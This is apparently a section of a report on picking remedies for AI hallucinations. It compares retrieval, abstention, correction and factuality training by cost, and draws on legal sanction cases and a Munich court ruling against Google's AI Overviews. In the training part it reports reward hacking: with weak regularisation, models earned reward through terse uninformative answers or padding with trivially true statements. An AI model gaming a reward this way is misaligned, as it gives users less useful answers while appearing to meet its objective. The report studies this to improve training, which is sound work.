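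## Choosing among the remedies

Once a company has measured what each remedy improves and what it makes worse, it should weigh the harm from wrong answers, the inconvenience of refusals and the price of running the system. Part of the choice is already made if the company has needs that no model can meet from memory.

### Needs that only retrieval can meet

A model can't have learned the result of an election held after its training ended, however well it recalls its training data. If 5% of users' questions concern facts this recent, a company needs retrieval for those questions but may not need it for the other 95%. It can identify the 5% by subject and send them to search regardless of the model's confidence.

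Private documents also have to come from outside the model. If they are short, such as a ten-page returns policy, the company can put the whole text in every prompt. This avoids the risk of a search missing the relevant page, though the model might still misread the text.

Answers that must cite a source need retrieval too, because models often invent references when working from memory. Even with retrieval, a real reference may not support the answer, as HalluHard showed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools with retrieval. Tools have probably improved since then, but a company that has to use retrieval may still need another remedy.

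### What errors have cost

AI errors that lead to court sanctions are among the few whose penalties are public. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of the year, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The database can't show how often legal tools make mistakes, because it includes only the mistakes that a court noticed.

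In 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $2,000 for filing a brief with invented cases, at rates of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. A later brief cited 15 hallucinated cases. The same rates would have allowed a fine of $16,500, but the court reduced it to $10,000 because the lawyer who filed it was seriously ill (ABA Journal, *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*).

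The fine can be a small part of the cost. In a family dispute over an Oregon winery, two lawyers filed briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The federal court fined them $15,500 under the state's schedule, which sets $500 for each reference to a nonexistent case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The lawyers also had to pay the other side's costs and fees, which were $94,704 according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026). The total is about $4,800 for each false item. The judge also dismissed the case for good, so the client lost a $12 million claim.

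The winery case is an outlier, as the judge said. In another Oregon appeal, the lawyers had to pay $8,044 of their opponent's fees, according to a notice from the Oregon Judicial Department. A New York lawyer whose false citations had already ended a case had to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

#### The Munich ruling

An error can also harm somebody who never used the system. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews (AI-written summaries of search results) linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The AI had confused them with dubious companies, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

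On 28 May, the Munich I Regional Court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than as search results (LG München I, 2026). None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew that they should. The court answered that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if readers can disprove it. It also found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

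The court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 each time Google repeats the banned statements. That is the maximum penalty for disobeying the court, so it can't be used as the cost of one wrong answer. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). If the ruling stands, a company operating in Germany can't rely on source links or a warning to shift responsibility for such errors to its users.

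### Comparing the options

The company runs every option on the same held-out questions and counts the wrong answers and refusals. For each 1,000 questions, the cost is

$$\text{total cost} = W\,c_W + D\,c_D + R$$

where *W* is the number of wrong answers, *D* the number of refusals, *c*_W and *c*_D what one of each costs, and *R* the cost of running the system. A right answer counts as zero. If some questions matter more or occur more often than others, the company should weight them accordingly.

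Running costs need to be measured because a price list gives only the price per token. Jackson and colleagues report what each model costs to complete AA-Omniscience because some models write far more reasoning than others, even though every model gets questions of the same length. Slow answers are also a problem if users give up waiting.

It makes sense to start with the options that take the least work:

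1. the model as it is
2. the same model, allowed to decline
3. a more reliable model
4. retrieval for all questions
5. retrieval behind a gate
6. post-hoc correction
7. combinations of these

The company may not have to test every remedy. A remedy can't save more than the remaining errors and refusals cost. If they cost $7 per 1,000 questions and a search service charges $10 for the same number, the company can rule out using retrieval on every question without building it.

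The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to agree on. A company that counts only its own losses will get a lower figure than one that also counts the losses of its users or of third parties like the Munich publishers. Trying several values is better than arguing over which one is right.

### A general-knowledge assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant answers everyday questions. A wrong answer does 20 cents' worth of harm on average, and a refusal costs 5 cents. A search costs 1 cent, and the gate triggers one for 30% of the questions. The corrector costs 1.8 cents per answer and has the error rates that Masimov and colleagues' data imply for cardiology, if we treat each answer as a single claim. The table gives results per 1,000 questions.

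| Option | Wrong | Declined | Running cost | Total if an error costs $0.20 | Total if an error costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it is | 40 | 10 | $2.00 | $10.50 | $82.50 |
| Allowed to decline | 22 | 50 | $2.00 | $8.90 | $48.50 |
| More reliable model | 20 | 15 | $6.00 | $10.75 | $46.75 |
| Retrieval for all questions | 15 | 5 | $12.00 | $15.25 | $42.25 |
| Retrieval behind a gate | 19 | 5 | $5.60 | $9.65 | $43.85 |
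| Model as it is, with correction | 33 | 10 | $20.00 | $27.10 | $86.50 |
| More reliable model with retrieval | 9 | 5 | $16.00 | $18.05 | $34.25 |
| The same, with correction | 10 | 5 | $34.00 | $36.25 | $54.25 |

If each error does 20 cents of harm, letting the model decline to answer is the cheapest option. Correction is the worst choice for the original model. It fixes about ten wrong answers but makes about three right ones wrong, so the company would pay $18 to avoid seven errors that do $1.40 of harm in total.

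The best option changes as errors become more expensive.

| Cost of an error | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 11 cents | Leave the model as it is |
| 11 to 45 cents | Let it decline |
| 45 cents to $1.04 | Retrieve behind a gate |
| Above $1.04 | Use the more reliable model with retrieval |

Correction is never the cheapest option. On the original model, it would start to save money when each error costs about $2.60, but at that point the more reliable model with retrieval is already much cheaper. Adding correction to that system makes it worse however much an error costs, because fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong, and the corrector introduces more errors than it fixes when the error rate is below 1.3%.

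Some of these differences are too small to matter. At 20 cents per error, the gate costs 75 cents more per 1,000 questions than letting the model decline. That figure depends partly on a difference of three errors in 1,000, which is too small for a test of ordinary size to measure. The company should treat the two as tied and pick the simpler one.

#### A few expensive questions

An average can hide a small number of very costly errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Some of these people presumably used a general assistant. Suppose 1% of the assistant's errors concern a court case and cost $100 each. The average cost of an error then rises from 20 cents to about $1.20, which makes the more reliable model with retrieval the cheapest option.

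Using that system for every question would waste money, so the company could send it only the legal questions. The ordinary model would handle the rest and decline to answer when its confidence is low. The company would need a reliable way to recognise legal questions, and would have to test that too, because missing one could cost as much as 500 ordinary errors.

### A legal research tool

This example is also invented, but the sanctions that make an error serious are real. Every answer must cite authorities, which rules out the closed-book options and a gate that would skip retrieval. An answer counts as wrong if it cites a nonexistent case or misstates a real one.

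In the winery case, each false item cost about $4,800. If one wrong answer in 50 reaches a court and somebody notices it, the expected cost per wrong answer is $96, or roughly $100. When the tool declines, a lawyer spends about ten minutes searching by hand, which costs $20. The corrector makes the same share of mistakes as in the first example but costs 10 cents per answer because legal sources are long. The table again gives results per 1,000 questions.

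| Option (all with retrieval) | Wrong | Declined | Running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 100 | 30 | $60 | $10,660 |
| Usual model, declining more often | 70 | 110 | $60 | $9,260 |
| More reliable model | 70 | 30 | $150 | $7,750 |
| Usual model with correction | 78 | 30 | $160 | $8,560 |
| More reliable model with correction | 56 | 30 | $250 | $6,450 |
| The same, declining more often | 35 | 100 | $250 | $5,750 |

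Adding correction to the more reliable model is now clearly worthwhile, since it costs $100 and prevents $1,400 of expected harm. The corrector is no more accurate than the one that was useless for the general assistant, but there are far more errors for it to find, and each causes 500 times as much harm.

Here too, the choice depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs less than $3, the usual model with nothing added is cheapest. From $3 to about $7, the more reliable model is cheapest, and above $7, adding correction saves money. The tool should decline more often only if an error costs more than about $67, because each refusal uses $20 of a lawyer's time.

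The assumption that one wrong answer in 50 leads to a sanction is a guess, and the winery case was unusually expensive. If the sanction were only Oregon's $500 fine for a fabricated citation, the expected cost of a wrong answer would be $10, which would still justify correction but not declining more often. If only one wrong answer in 500 led to such a fine, the expected cost would be $1 and the usual model would be enough, at least for a company that ignores the other harm a wrong answer can do.

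Even with the best option, 35 of the 900 answers it gives are wrong, or about 4%, so lawyers would have to check what they file. The easiest check is to look up every cited case in a database of court records, such as the free ones from Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project. A lookup can show that a case doesn't exist, but checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more work. Hicks also warns that some AI mistakes produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a lookup would miss those.

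### Training the model to make fewer errors

A company that controls a model's weights can also train it to be more factual. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, using a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt. For each answer, the system retrieves relevant passages from web pages saved in advance, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise, however many of the answer's claims are right.

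An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. To stop the model from simply declining everything, training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. It maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

where *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β was too low, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

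The table shows, in per cent, how training changed Qwen3-8B's short answers. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The shares of correct answers, and of refusals before training, are calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA, after | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, before | 49 | 50 | 1 |
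| GPQA, after | 44 | 28 | 28 |

By the cost formula, the change is an improvement on both sets if a wrong answer is at least about 1.2 times as bad as a refusal, ignoring the cost of training. The change did not erase the model's knowledge, since its accuracy was slightly higher than before on both sets when Chen and colleagues told it to guess.

In long answers, the share of wrong claims fell from 62% to 38%. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the model was mostly leaving out claims it would have got wrong.

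Other skills changed little. Qwen3-8B's average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding went from 61.6 to 62.2, and the smaller model's from 58.7 to 58.2. A reward based on the share of supported claims reduced errors in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how good a model's replies are, from 54.7 to 42.2. The binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. Because the share-based reward gave partial credit, the model could increase its reward by adding irrelevant facts or vague statements that were trivially true.

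These results may slightly overstate how well skills survived, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any skill test fell by more than 10%, then used the same tests to report that skills had survived. A company should check skills that played no part in the training, especially those its users need.

It should also vary the prompt, because asking for a short reply undid similar training in Moon's experiment with OLMo 3. Rewarding "I don't know" has worked better in larger models, but none of these experiments used a model close to the current best, so the size of the gain on such a model is unknown.

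Training costs the same however many questions the model later answers. If training costs $20,000 and the model answers ten million questions before the company replaces it, training adds $2 per 1,000 questions. For the general assistant, this would be cheaper than searching for every question. A small firm with only 100,000 questions would pay $200 per 1,000, so it would do better to choose a different model.

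### When to test again

A new model version needs a complete retest, because its closed-book answers, its use of retrieved text and the meaning of its confidence scores can all change. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a company can ask for a fixed version, or test the system on a small set of questions every day and investigate if the grades shift.

An upgrade can make an existing remedy unnecessary. In the legal example, once fewer than about 1.7% of the answers are wrong before correction, the corrector does either more harm than good or too little good to justify its price.

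The company has to retest everything that uses retrieval if it changes its search index, for example by adding an archive, splitting documents differently or switching search providers. The closed-book results remain valid as long as the model and prompt stay the same.

New kinds of question need their own sample. A shop's assistant that starts getting questions about import tax may score much lower on those than it does overall. The system can also suggest new questions to users. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete offered the German word for "scam" after the name of the publishers' shop, and that search produced the false summary. A company whose product suggests questions should include them in the test.

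If only a price or the estimated cost of an error changes, as it might after a court ruling on liability, the company can redo the calculation with its old counts. If the ruling concerned something the test had left out, such as statements about named businesses, the company would also need to add new questions.

### What to keep on record

Anyone can redo the cost comparison if the company records the wrong answers, refusals and running cost for every option it tested, including those it rejected. A critic who thinks an error in the legal tool costs $500 instead of $100 can then check whether the choice would change.

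To check the counts themselves, an outsider also needs:

- the questions, how the company chose and weighted them, and the reference answers
- the exact model versions, prompts and settings, and the date of the search index
- every answer, with the passages that the system retrieved for it
- the grader's instructions and verdicts, and the results of the human audit
- the assumed costs of an error and a refusal, with the reasons for them

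Jackson and colleagues set a good example for reporting the test itself. They name the grader, print the prompts and provide 600 public questions, so others can repeat much of the work. A company with confidential questions could instead let an independent auditor see them and publish only the totals for each question type.

The company should also keep a record of the live system's answers, with the date and the sources used. In the Munich case, Google disputed that its search engine had displayed the summaries. The court accepted the publishers' saved copies, which were attached to emails, and a printout of a results page as sufficient evidence. Without its own records, an operator can't tell whether such a complaint is justified, or whether the search, the model or the checker caused the error.
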